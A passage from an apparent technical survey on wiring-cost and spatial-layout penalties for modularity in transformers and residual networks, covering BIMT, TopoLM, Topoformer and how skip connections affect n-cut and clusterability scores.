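rebalanced, w ≈ 2.24 and r ≈ 0.45: cost ≈ 1.12 + 1.12 = 2.24

The rebalanced link has exactly the same effect as the original. The weight over the short distance has grown and the weight over the long distance has shrunk, until each contributes half the cost. In general, the lowest cost of a link of strength s over distances d₁ and d₂ is 2√(s × d₁ × d₂). Plain ReLU networks allow the same rebalancing between consecutive layers, but in a residual network one larger write weight can allow smaller read weights in every later layer. If ten later layers each read the coordinate over a distance of 2.5, equal weights cost 25.5 and rebalanced weights cost about 7.1.

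Rebalancing can also mislead anyone who inspects the weights afterwards. In the single link above, only the read crosses between modules. The clusterability score C (the share of squared weight inside modules), measured over both weights, rises from 0.5 with equal weights to 0.96 after rebalancing, although A affects B just as much. The link may also be hard to see in a drawing, because Liu and colleagues scale each line's thickness relative to the largest weight in its layer, which can make a long, weak read too thin to see.

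The attention pattern can also connect modules with little wiring penalty, depending on where the designer places each head's neurons. If they are spread over the full width, the query and key neurons can sit above module A while the value neurons sit above module B. A's coordinates then determine which tokens B receives values from, and every weight involved runs straight up. Giving all of a head's neurons the same horizontal position prevents this, because the head then needs long weights to read from one module and move values for another.

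### Rescaling under normalization

A network that normalizes the stream before every read, including the final read by the output matrix, can lower its wiring cost by shrinking its embedding and everything its layers write. This also lowers a penalty on virtual weights. The network's function stays the same, except for the effect of the small constant that normalization layers add to avoid dividing by zero.

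Suppose a network's embedding and write weights contribute 40 to the penalty and its read weights contribute 60, leaving biases aside. Shrinking the embedding and write weights to a tenth of their size reduces the total from 100 to 64. The penalty doesn't include the learned factors in the normalization layers, because they are not matrices. Making those factors ten times larger and the read weights ten times smaller reduces the total to 10. Every matrix in a standard transformer either reads from the stream or writes to it, so the same rescaling can be repeated to lower the total further.

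Without the learned factors, the read weights of ReLU MLPs and the value matrices could still shrink. Shrinking them only makes a layer's output smaller, and normalization cancels that if all layers' outputs shrink alike. The query, key and output matrices would have to keep their size, although in transformers that also normalize queries and keys, the query and key matrices can shrink too.

The incentive to keep connections short also weakens as the weights shrink. At a tenth of the scale, replacing a long connection with a short one lowers the penalty by only a tenth as much, while any increase in task loss is as large as before. A researcher might see the penalty fall steadily during training and conclude that the network is becoming more local, when the penalty is actually losing its effect.

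The effect of weight decay, a standard method that shrinks all weights regardless of distance, is evidence that training takes this route. In experiments in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank the output layer, whose scale affects the function, much less than the layers whose scale does not. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) explains why. When the scale of weights has no effect on the function, weight decay directly changes only their overall size, not their proportions, so it does not directly limit what they compute, though it can still influence training indirectly.

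A wiring cost is different because it penalizes long connections more than short ones, so it affects their relative strengths. Rescaling would therefore weaken the penalty but not cancel it. How much it would weaken the penalty in a real transformer is unknown, because the only published BIMT transformer had no normalization.

### Choosing the form of the cost

An absolute cost, the sum of distance times weight size, is the easiest to write and pushes towards sparsity as well as locality, but it depends on the scale of the weights. *Position* (2025), an audit of measures meant to predict how well networks generalize, describes a way to make a normalized network's weights arbitrarily large during training without changing the function it computes at any step. The audit did not cover wiring costs, but the same argument applies, so comparing the raw wiring costs of two normalized networks is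 meaningless unless something fixes the scale of their weights.

The table compares this cost with four alternatives. The second column assumes that the network keeps normalization.

| Cost of a connection | Effect of shrinking everything written to the stream | Effect of trading write size for read size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance × weight size | Lowers it | Lowers it | Has no fixed scale |
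| The same, divided by the matrix's total weight size | None | Can lower it | Falls if the network adds useless short weights |
| Distance × 1 for any nonzero weight | None | None | Charges a weak weight as much as a strong one |
| Distance × weight² × activation² | Lowers the charge on writes | Lowers the charge on writes | Depends on the data |
| Distance × size of the write-read product | Lowers it | None | Very many products |

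The relative cost in the second row is the average length of a matrix's connections, weighted by their strength. A matrix with a single weight of 1 over a distance of 2.5 has a relative cost of 2.5. Adding short connections whose weights have a total size of 9 lowers it to 0.7, even if they feed neurons whose outputs are unused. Keeping a small absolute penalty alongside the relative one would discourage this padding, but it would also restore some of the incentive to shrink weights.

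Counting nonzero weights instead of summing their sizes avoids both kinds of rescaling. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They did not use distances, but a designer could add them by ranking the weights by size divided by distance. This would favour short connections and still be unaffected by the overall scale of a matrix, though nobody seems to have tried it.

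The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. In one model, the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head in layer 10 reads this from the residual stream to choose the closing mark. The sparsity limit counts the weights that write and read this signal, but adds nothing for the layers that the skip connections carry it past. The result doesn't show that the limit made the network use this route more. The method also needs 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary models with similar ability.

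In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) propose penalizing activity as well as weights. Noise in real neurons grows with activity, so they calculated how much such noise would add to a network's error and arrived at a penalty that multiplies each neuron's squared activation by its squared outgoing weights. In small feedforward networks learning four independent functions, this penalty produced four separate modules, while a penalty on squared weights alone produced none. Penalizing squared weights doesn't discourage mixing, because rotating the neurons' activity leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

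Their penalty doesn't include distance, but multiplying it by distance would give the cost in the fourth row. In the rebalanced link above, the read weight fell from 1 to 0.45 while the coordinate's value rose by the same factor, so the penalty on the read would stay the same. This doesn't prevent rebalancing when the long connection is the write and the short one is the read, because shrinking the write and enlarging the read still lowers the cost. With their penalty, the number of training examples needed for modules to appear also grew exponentially with the number of independent functions.

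The last row penalizes the virtual weights between neurons in different layers, using the distance between the neurons themselves. The penalty on a link doesn't depend on how the network divides the link's strength between the write and read weights. But for GPT-2 Small's MLP layers alone, it would involve 66 pairs of layers and about 620 million products, five times the number of parameters in the whole model, so a training run would have to sample a few pairs at each step.

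### Matrices, ordering and normalization

Penalizing every trained matrix, as Liu and colleagues do, is the safest default for a small transformer. The reason to exempt some matrices is that penalizing them can hurt task performance. The embedding and output matrices have to connect every token to the stream, and L1-style penalties on them may remove rare tokens' weights before they remove any communication between modules. A designer who exempts these matrices should still penalize all the MLP and attention weights, because penalizing only the weights that read from the stream would leave sideways writes unpenalized.

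One could also try to penalize the skip connection by giving it trained weights, but He and colleagues' image classifiers did much worse with learned skips. A gentler option is to add 0.5 to the distance for every layer between a write and a read. This is possible only with a penalty on write-read products, because a single matrix doesn't specify where its signal came from or where it will go.

If each layer had its own ordering of the stream, the skip connection could carry values across the full width without penalty. A swapping procedure that reordered each layer separately would find such arrangements, because they lower the penalty and leave the network's function unchanged. MLP neurons and heads, however, can have a separate ordering in each layer.

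A shared ordering means each swap takes more computation to evaluate, because moving one coordinate changes distances in every layer. In a transformer, no trained weight joins two stream coordinates directly, so if the neurons and heads stay in place, each coordinate's contribution to the wiring cost depends only on its own position. Finding the best ordering is then a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. These algorithms could replace the pairwise swaps on the stream.

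Removing normalization prevents the network from freely rescaling the whole stream and prevents modules from affecting each other through the shared scale. This is reasonable for a network of a few layers. In deeper networks, normalization helps keep training stable, and Baroni and colleagues removed it from GPT-2 only by fine-tuning models already trained with it. A wiring cost applied during the original training would therefore still have to account for normalization.

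If normalization stays, RMSNorm is easier to handle than LayerNorm. Gao and colleagues chose it because subtracting the mean would make zero coordinates nonzero, and because its learned factors can merge into the read matrices that follow. A wiring cost on the merged matrices then includes those factors. The designer can divide the wiring cost of the writes and the embedding by the average root mean square of the stream, so that shrinking everything doesn't lower it. A network could still inflate the average by writing a large constant into one coordinate, but normalization would then shrink the other coordinates, and reading them would take larger weights, which the penalty counts. The route through the shared scale remains open and needs its own penalty term.

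### Use on larger networks

Liu and colleagues suggested fine-tuning large language models with BIMT, but there seems to be no published wiring-cost experiment on a residual network larger than their two-layer transformer. Later work with distance costs has mostly used recurrent networks. *Growing Brains* applied BIMT to a recurrent network that learned related tasks, and found that neurons with similar functions ended up close together. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) compared eleven versions of a recurrent network, some of which used the coordinates of real neurons to set the distances. Other researchers have used connection costs in reinforcement learning. Spatial penalties on language models have acted on activations instead of weights.

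Two recent methods let training move the neurons, which would remove the need for swaps. However, the neurons could also lower the penalty by crowding together, without changing any connection. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) deals with this by dividing all distances by their mean. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) connects two neurons in neighbouring layers only if they are within a fixed radius of each other, and does not penalise distance. Applied unchanged to a residual network, this rule would leave the skip connection as unrestricted as BIMT does.

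The closest work on larger residual models penalizes connections without assigning them lengths. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) treats each path from a component that writes to the stream to a later component that reads from it as a separate connection, giving 2,041 connections in GPT-2 Small and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. The method repeatedly cuts the connections that matter least for one behaviour, then trains a small set of added weights to restore the model's original outputs. It undoes a cut if accuracy on the behaviour falls by more than five percentage points or perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) on other text rises by more than 5%. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits had on average an eighth as many connections as those found by the strongest previously published method that doesn't change the model's weights.

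The method removes whole connections, so shrinking weights does not help a model meet the target, and a connection spanning ten layers counts the same as one between neighbouring layers. The method simplifies one behaviour at a time and doesn't divide the model into modules. But it shows that training can reduce the number of direct write-to-read connections a behaviour needs in models of up to four billion parameters. A wiring-cost penalty could use the same list of connections, assign each component a position, and penalise each connection more the farther apart its two components are.

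## Penalizing the spatial layout of activations in transformers

BIMT penalizes a network's connections, whereas a spatial-layout penalty such as TopoLM's encourages neighbouring units on a grid to respond alike, as a proxy for short wiring. The idea comes from neuroscience. Nearby neurons in the cortex often respond to similar things, and a common explanation is that neurons with similar responses share inputs and targets, so keeping them together shortens the wiring.

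The stand-in is weaker in a transformer. The units of one layer's output have no connections to each other, since all the weights run between layers. If each layer has its own grid, as in most of these models, the distance between units in different layers is undefined.

### TopoLM's loss

TopoLM is a GPT-2-style model with 12 blocks. Its residual stream has 784 coordinates, so the output of each attention or MLP layer fills a grid of 28 × 28. For each such output k, Rathi and colleagues compute

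SL_k = ½ × (1 − corr(r_k, d_k))

Here r_k lists the correlation between the activations of every pair of units over a batch of text, and d_k lists the inverse of the distance between the same two units. The loss is 0 if similarity falls off with distance exactly as d_k does, 0.5 if similarity and distance are unrelated, and 1 if the relation is exactly reversed. The full training loss is

total loss = task loss + 2.5 × (sum of SL_k over all layers)

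To save computation, each training step compares units only within five random neighbourhoods per layer, each reaching five units out from its centre. Units on opposite sides of the grid are never compared, so two distant clusters can do the same thing without raising the loss.

Rathi and colleagues take each layer's activations before normalization and before the layer's output is added to the residual stream. The loss therefore covers only what each layer adds, not the stream itself. The MLPs' inner neurons and the queries, keys and values have no positions. The loss doesn't penalize weights, so a unit at one edge of the map can depend on any coordinate of the stream. This penalty would not block any of the routes in the table of routes between two modules.

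A spatial penalty based on correlations has one advantage over a wiring cost. The network can't lower it by rescaling its weights, because correlations don't change when a unit's activations shrink. But this also means that an orderly map lowers the loss as much in a layer whose output is too small to matter as in a layer that does most of the computation.

### What the penalty cost and what it produced

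At the end of training, TopoLM's spatial loss summed across layers was 0.108. If the sum covers all 24 outputs, a layout unrelated to the activity would score about 12, so the model satisfied the penalty almost completely. Its validation loss was 3.075, against 2.966 for a control trained without the penalty, so it typically gave the correct next token about 10% less probability than the control did. It scored 0.71 on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, against 0.76 for the control. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it did slightly better than the control (0.68 against 0.65).

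Rathi and colleagues compared each unit's responses to verbs and nouns, then used Moran's I to measure how alike neighbouring units were. Moran's I is near 0 for a random map and approaches 1 for a smooth one. TopoLM did form clusters, scoring 0.48 against the control's 0.11. Blurring the activations to imitate a brain scan raised these scores to 0.81 and 0.60, so much of the clustering in the blurred maps comes from the blurring. The clustering also depended on the words' meaning. The verb–noun map scored 0.80 with concrete words such as "goose" and "knit" but only 0.23 with abstract words, consistent with a brain-imaging study that found the verb–noun difference only for concrete words.

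These results show that the penalty organizes the maps and that the organization has some linguistic content. Rathi and colleagues did not test which abilities the model loses when a cluster is removed.

### One pattern repeated through the layers

Rathi and colleagues also trained a version in which each unit had the same position in every layer. This model lowered its spatial loss by passing the same spatial pattern through the network, so it did not have to learn a separate map for each layer. In the maps in the paper's appendix, the verb and noun regions recur from layer to layer.

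Their countermeasure is to shuffle the positions. Before training, they randomly permute the units' places on the grid, with a different permutation for each layer, and keep those places fixed from then on. Four coordinates in a row are enough to show the effect. Suppose layer 1 writes a signal s to coordinates 1 and 2 and an unrelated signal t to coordinates 3 and 4, and layer 2 writes the same thing again:

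layer 2 in the order 1, 2, 3, 4: s s t t, spatial loss 0.15

layer 2 in the order 1, 3, 2, 4: s t s t, spatial loss 0.78

With the same order in both layers, the copy scores as well as the original. With the shuffled order, layer 2 gets back to 0.15 only if it writes s to coordinates 1 and 3 instead, which requires different write weights. The penalty doesn't apply to those weights, so a network could still learn to produce the same spatial pattern in every layer. Shuffling only prevents it from getting that pattern by repeating what is already in the residual stream.

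Rathi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the "feed-forward nature" of the transformer. They did not test the effects of the skip connections and the layers' weights separately, but their setup suggests that the pattern depends on both.

The spatial loss applies to each layer's own output, which doesn't include patterns already in the residual stream. To lower its loss, each layer therefore has to write the pattern again with its own weights.

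Shuffling helped, which is evidence that the repeated pattern depended on the skip connections. In a plain network, shuffling would make no difference, because swapping neurons doesn't change what the network computes, as in BIMT. Since the weights start out random, shuffling the positions only renames the neurons. In a transformer, the residual stream ties each coordinate of one layer's output to the same coordinate of the next, so if shuffling removed the repeated pattern, the pattern must have relied on this tie.

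This is a direct observation of a network meeting a locality penalty by a shortcut, which is rare in this literature. It is less clear how much the penalty increased the repetition. An unpenalized transformer may also write similar patterns in successive layers, but they would look like noise because no penalty has sorted its grid. Correlating the verb–noun values of the same coordinates in successive layers, in both the control and the unshuffled model, could test this. The shortcut shows that 24 low spatial losses may reflect a single layout used 24 times, but it does not show a hidden flow of information between modules.

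For a researcher who wants modules, shuffling the layout may be worse than the shortcut it is meant to block. Shuffling assigns the same coordinate to different regions in different layers, so the skip connection can carry information between modules. If a region covers a quarter of the grid, only about a quarter of its coordinates will fall in the same quarter of the next layer's grid, and the skip connection delivers the rest to other regions. Rathi and colleagues had a good reason to shuffle, since they wanted a model of the brain, whose hierarchy differs from a transformer's. They list the lack of one coherent tissue across layers as a limitation. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation by routing information between layers through one continuous sheet of units.

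### Topoformer's local connections

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) restricts connections instead of adding a penalty, but only inside attention. Each layer has a single head, whose query and key dimensions are arranged on grids. Topoformer replaces QKᵀ with QMKᵀ, where M is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that sums each local pool of query dimensions before the dot product with the key. The head's write matrix is also local, so each output unit receives input only from value units near its own position.

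These limits don't stop any coordinate of the stream from affecting any other. The value matrix, which comes just before the local write matrix, is fully connected. If the write matrix passes each unit on unchanged, which the local rule allows, the value matrix can still send any coordinate's content to any output, so the product of the two can be any matrix. Much the same holds for the scores, because the query weights can undo the pooling whenever M has an inverse. The MLPs and skip connections remain unrestricted. The design therefore makes some solutions easier to learn without ruling others out. Local connections alone did not produce clear maps, so the researchers also had to initialize the write matrix with large positive weights.

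In a one-layer model that classified film reviews, accuracy was 83% with ordinary attention, 81% with local pooling and 75% with both changes. A 16-layer Topoformer averaged 75.3 on GLUE, compared with 76.9 for a single-head control and 78.1 for a multi-head model. Its units formed smooth maps of properties such as whether a sentence was about something living. But the average pattern of activity across units was almost the same for both kinds of sentence, and the maps show small deviations from that pattern. Ordinary models behave the same way, so Topoformer makes these differences easier to see on a grid without giving each kind of sentence its own part of the network.

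The two methods also differ in where clusters appear. When Rathi and colleagues tested Topoformer on verbs and nouns, its unthresholded map was smoother than TopoLM's, with a Moran's I of 0.66, but only about a tenth of its units responded significantly differently to verbs than to nouns. They suggest that this is partly because Topoformer organizes only attention, which mainly relates tokens to each other, while the test items were only one or two words long. A smooth map alone is therefore poor evidence that its regions have different functions.

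### Penalizing activations or penalizing weights

A related family of penalties rewards neighbours for having similar incoming weights. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, arrange the rows of a weight matrix on a grid, blur the grid, and reward the network for keeping the original close to the blurred copy:

loss = −average of cos(C_i, C′_i)

C_i is one layer of the grid, holding every unit's weight from input i, and C′_i is its blurred version. In language models, the penalty applies to the read matrix of each MLP, so the grid holds the MLP's inner neurons. No skip connection ties these neurons to those of other layers, so the network can't reuse one layout the way the unshuffled TopoLM did. On BLiMP, the penalized 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo models did about as well as the unpenalized one. The penalty doesn't apply to the write matrices or attention, and it measures only how similar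 neighbours' weights are, not how far their signals travel.

Two neurons with identical incoming weights respond identically to every input, but neurons with similar activations need not have similar weights. For example, if coordinates 1 and 7 of the residual stream carry the same signal on the training data, a neuron that reads only coordinate 1 will be perfectly correlated with one that reads only coordinate 7. A network can therefore meet an activation penalty by changing what earlier layers write to the stream, and the similarity between activations may vanish on new data.

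Truong and Hasson, in *Beyond topography*, compared the two approaches. In their largest experiment they fine-tuned ResNet34, an image classifier with skip connections, after adding a layer of 256 units on a 16 × 16 grid. One penalty was lower when adjacent units had correlated activations, and the other was lower when they had similar incoming weights. The table gives the results at the stronger of two penalty settings, averaged over five networks. Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activity varies. The last row gives the same measurement after scaling every image's activations to the same overall size.

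| | No penalty | Activation penalty | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Moran's I | about 0 | about 0.3 | about 0.72 |
| Effective dimensionality | 52.9 | 1.0 | 21.2 |
| The same, after scaling | 51.6 | 44.3 | 21.2 |

Under the activation penalty, nearly all 256 units rose and fell together from image to image. Adjacent units were highly correlated, as the penalty required, but so were units at opposite corners, which means the network satisfied the penalty without becoming local. The information needed for classification remained in small differences between units, which become visible once the shared signal is removed. Only the weight penalty put strongly correlated units close together, and it did so by actually compressing the activity.

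This shortcut doesn't need a skip connection between modules, but a transformer would make it easy. Normalization divides out the overall size of the residual stream, so a rise and fall shared across units could satisfy the penalty and then largely disappear before reaching the next layer. TopoLM's loss only partly prevents this. It favors similarity that falls off with distance, so perfectly uniform activity would not improve the score, but the size of the drop doesn't matter. Correlations that decline from 0.99 to 0.95 can score as well as correlations that decline from 0.9 to 0.1, so users of this loss need to see the raw correlations as well as the score.

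Truong and Hasson penalize the distance between the weight vectors of neighbouring units. This distance falls when all the weights shrink, so a normalized transformer could lower the penalty through the same rescaling that undermines wiring costs. TopoNets avoids this problem by using cosine similarity, which does not change when all the weights shrink by the same factor.

### Similar neighbours and independent modules

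Neither kind of similarity implies independence. Suppose all of module A's units carry a signal a, and all of module B's units carry a signal b that an earlier layer computed partly from a. Neighbours within each module are perfectly alike and the map has two clean regions, but changing a in that earlier layer also changes b. Conversely, a module that does something complicated needs units that respond differently from each other, and these differences increase a spatial-layout penalty even if the module has no connection to the rest of the network.

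Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) came closer to testing function in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, where they trained vision transformers with a penalty on differences between neighbouring units' weights in the attention write matrices. For each of 20 image classes, they took the 16 units that responded most to the class and copied those units' activations from an image of that class into a run on another image. Without the penalty, this changed the model's output 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random units. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79, but accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6% and single units became no more selective.

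The penalty thus seems to concentrate influence over a class in fewer units, but the evidence is limited because the 60 measurements per setting come from only three trained networks. Comparing the networks' averages gives p = 0.082. Ranka and colleagues chose the units by activity, not position, and the units were barely clustered, lying only 6% closer together than in the unpenalized networks. Copying them in shows that they can push the output towards a class, but not whether the model needs them for that class or whether other classes also depend on them.

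## Computing a modularity score that counts skip connections

After training a network with a modularity penalty, researchers usually use the n-cut or the clusterability score C to measure how much of its weight crosses between modules. Both normally count only stored weights, so a network can score well while one module feeds another through a skip connection.

### The graph and the n-cut

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* starts by turning a trained network into a graph. Each neuron, input and output is a node. An edge joins two nodes in neighbouring layers, and its weight A_ij is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. The graph omits biases.

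In a convolutional network the nodes are channels, and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that maps one channel to the other. If batch normalization follows (a layer that rescales each channel using statistics gathered during training), the researchers fold its scaling into the edge weights. The score then needs three quantities:

degree of neuron i: d_i = the sum of A_ij over all j

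volume of a group: vol(X) = the sum of d_i over the neurons in X

n-cut = the sum over groups of (edge weight leaving X) / vol(X)

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives the average share of a group's attached weight that leaves the group. With k equal groups chosen at random, that share is about 1 − 1/k, so the n-cut is about k − 1. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) puts a factor of ½ in front of the sum, which halves every score.

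No known algorithm finds the division with the lowest n-cut efficiently, so researchers approximate it with spectral clustering:

1. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D and compute the normalized Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each has one entry per neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to have similar entries.
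3. Treat each neuron's k entries as a point in k-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest group centre and recomputing the centres.
5. Compute the n-cut of the resulting groups.

A researcher who assigned modules before training can compute the n-cut of those modules directly. Clustering the network as well shows whether it divides more cleanly in some other way.

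### Shuffled controls

A network with a few large weights and many small ones can have a low n-cut no matter how its weights are arranged. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* therefore shuffles the entries within each weight matrix, clusters the shuffled network and computes its n-cut, repeating this 50 times, or 100 times for large networks. The arrangement of the trained network's weights helps explain its low n-cut only if that n-cut is lower than those of the shuffled copies.

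The control can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment, networks saw two small pictures of clothing side by side. In one version of the task, both pictures came from the same class. In the other, the classes were independent and the network had to add the two class numbers modulo 10, which should favour processing the pictures separately. Before pruning, the networks trained on the second version had a higher n-cut (9.88 against 9.78), which made them look less clusterable. But their shuffled copies also had a higher average n-cut (10.25 against 9.92), and relative to those copies, the networks trained on the second version were more clusterable.

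For pruned networks, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* adds a stricter control that shuffles only the nonzero weights. This keeps the pattern of connections, so it tests whether the sizes of the remaining weights matter too. The trained networks scored lower than these shuffled copies as well.

Shuffled copies can also score misleadingly low. Networks trained on handwritten digits with an L1 penalty and then pruned had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. Shuffling such uneven matrices probably leaves small groups of neurons almost disconnected, and separating these groups adds almost nothing to the n-cut. Researchers who use L1 or a wiring cost should check the shuffled copies for such groups.

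The number of groups also affects the results. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* mostly uses 12 groups, and pruned plain networks gave similar results with 4, 7 or 10. With two groups, none of 40 networks scored lower than all its shuffled copies, and both kinds of network had n-cuts of 0.31 to 0.33. Values this low suggest that the algorithm was separating early layers from late ones. If a network has five equally heavy weight matrices, as these networks roughly might, cutting it at the middle matrix gives an n-cut of 0.4, whereas randomly halving every layer gives about 1. Such a split between early and late layers doesn't show whether the network has modules that run side by side.

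### The clusterability score C

For modules fixed in advance, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues define the score as

C = (sum of w² over weights inside modules) / (sum of w² over all weights)

C is 1 if no weight crosses between modules. With k equal modules, a randomly placed weight has a 1/k chance of starting and ending in the same module, so the chance level is 0.5 for two modules and 0.25 for four. Unequal modules raise it. If one module has 90% of the neurons in each layer and the other has 10%, chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Scores are easier to compare after rescaling:

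(C − chance) / (1 − chance)

The image classifier that scored about 0.6 with two groups gets 0.2 on this scale, assuming that the groups are equal.

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) applies the modularity score Q to the similarity between neurons. Q is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected if edges were placed at random in proportion to each neuron's total edge weight. For k equal groups, Q is at most 1 − 1/k, which explains the limit of 0.5 in Béna and Goodman's two-module networks.

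Golechha and colleagues report in a revised abstract that the models they trained for a high C form smaller circuits but show no more task specialization than ordinary models.

### How skip connections drop out

Hod and colleagues explain in a footnote that when a unit feeds several layers through skip connections, as in a ResNet, they treat its input to each layer as a separate neuron. No edge joins these copies, so the clustering algorithm can put them in different groups without penalty, even though they have the same value.

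*Clusterability in Neural Networks* also scores ResNets but doesn't explain where their skip connections go. Filan's thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), includes both studies, but the chapter with the ResNet scores gives no rule either, and the next chapter repeats the footnote about separate neurons. Both studies probably used the same rule, since the later one builds on the earlier method, but the publications don't confirm this. The software *nn-clustering-pytorch*, from humancompatibleai, lists convolutions and batch normalization among its supported layers, but not skip connections.

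The table gives the published scores for 12 groups in networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

| Network | Has skip connections | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | No | 7.800 | 8.213 |
| VGG-19 | No | 7.330 | 7.655 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | Yes | 6.318 | 6.375 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 4.125 | 4.185 |

ResNet-50 looks almost twice as clusterable as VGG-16, but so do copies of ResNet-50 with the weights shuffled within each layer. The difference between the two networks must therefore come from the shape of the graph and the mix of weights in each layer, not from how training arranged the weights. Depth is one likely reason, since a deep network can be divided into blocks of consecutive layers by cutting little edge weight. Skip edges would cross the boundaries between these blocks and increase the weight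 cut, but the published figures aren't enough to determine by how much.

ResNet-50's gap is only 1.4%, but it equals about 60 standard deviations because the shuffled copies barely differ from one another. Reporting only the number of standard deviations would make a small effect look very large.

Hod and colleagues also removed each cluster's neurons one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. On their scale, 1 means equal damage. Clusters based on weights averaged 1.21 in VGG-16 but 0.93 in ResNet-18. Missing skip edges are unlikely to be the main reason for this difference, because clusters based on correlated activity, which can link neurons in any two layers, showed a similar one, at 1.13 and 0.98. Residual networks may instead tolerate deletions better, as Veit and colleagues found.

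### A worked example

Take the two-coordinate network in which A's neuron in layer 1 writes into B's coordinate. Up to the neurons of layer 2, its graph has eight nodes: the stream coordinates before layer 1 (s₁ and s₂), the neurons of layer 1 (a₁ and b₁), the coordinates after layer 1 (t₁ and t₂), and the neurons of layer 2 (a₂ and b₂). Every edge has weight 1:

stored weights: s₁–a₁, s₂–b₁, a₁–t₂, t₁–a₂, t₂–b₂

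skip connections: s₁–t₁, s₂–t₂

Without the skip edges, the graph has three disconnected pieces: {s₁, a₁, t₂, b₂}, {s₂, b₁} and {t₁, a₂}. Putting the first piece in one group and the other two in a second group cuts no edges, so the best two-way n-cut is 0. But this division assigns coordinate 1 to one group before layer 1 and to the other group after it.

Adding the skip edges changes the degrees:

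| | s₁ | a₁ | t₁ | a₂ | s₂ | b₁ | t₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Degree without skips | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Degree with skips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both modules now have a volume of 7, and the only edge between them is a₁–t₂, the write from A into B's coordinate:

n-cut = 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7 ≈ 0.29

No other division scores lower. The graph is now connected, so every division cuts at least one edge, and a division that cuts only one edge scores lowest when its two parts have equal volume. The division that previously scored 0 now cuts both skip edges and scores 2/8 + 2/6 ≈ 0.58.

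For modules fixed in advance, however, adding skip edges improves the score. Without them, A and B each have a volume of 5, and their n-cut is 2/5, or 0.40. The skip edges lie inside the modules, so they increase the volumes without adding to the cut. The size of this effect depends on the weight given to a skip edge, which is arbitrary:

| Treatment of skip connections | Best two-way n-cut | n-cut of A and B |
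|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 0.40 |
| Edges of weight 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Edges of weight 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Edges of weight 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One node per coordinate | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a skip edge has a weight of 0.5, cutting it lowers the score less than cutting the write from A to B, so the best division again splits a coordinate between groups. This could easily happen in a transformer. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer read every coordinate. If their weights averaged 0.1 in absolute value, a coordinate's edges to one layer would add up to about 307, and a skip edge of weight 1 would hardly affect the clustering.

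The method in the last row doesn't require choosing a weight. It merges s₁ with t₁ and s₂ with t₂, so each coordinate is a single node that belongs to one module throughout the network. This method is the better default for a residual stream.

C has the same problem. Four of the five stored weights lie inside modules, so C is 0.8, and adding the skips as two more weights raises it to 0.86. Counting skip connections properly requires computing C from virtual weights. Multiplying layer 1's write matrix by layer 2's read matrix gives a matrix with one nonzero entry, from a₁ to b₂. These neurons are in different modules, so C for this pair of layers is 0.

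### Good scores without modularity

Disconnected neurons can also make scores misleading. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports that some networks trained with L2 regularization, which penalizes squared weights, had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. A disconnected group adds nothing to the n-cut, so a network with one large non-modular group and eleven tiny isolated ones can score almost 0. The researchers retrained such networks until the n-cut was well above zero. Removing the isolated neurons and clustering the rest would be better, because retraining selects networks by their score. Reporting each group's share of the total volume also exposes the problem.

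The rebalancing that lowers a network's wiring cost can also improve its modularity score by making the weights between modules relatively small. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a combined length of √2 after every training step and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

That fixes the scale of neurons but not of stream coordinates. In the worked example, suppose everything written into coordinate 2, including the input, shrinks to a tenth of its size, while the weights that read it grow tenfold. If there is no normalization, the network computes the same function. With one node per coordinate, the volumes become 4.1 for A and 40.1 for B, and the crossing edge has weight 0.1:

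n-cut = 0.1/4.1 + 0.1/40.1 ≈ 0.03

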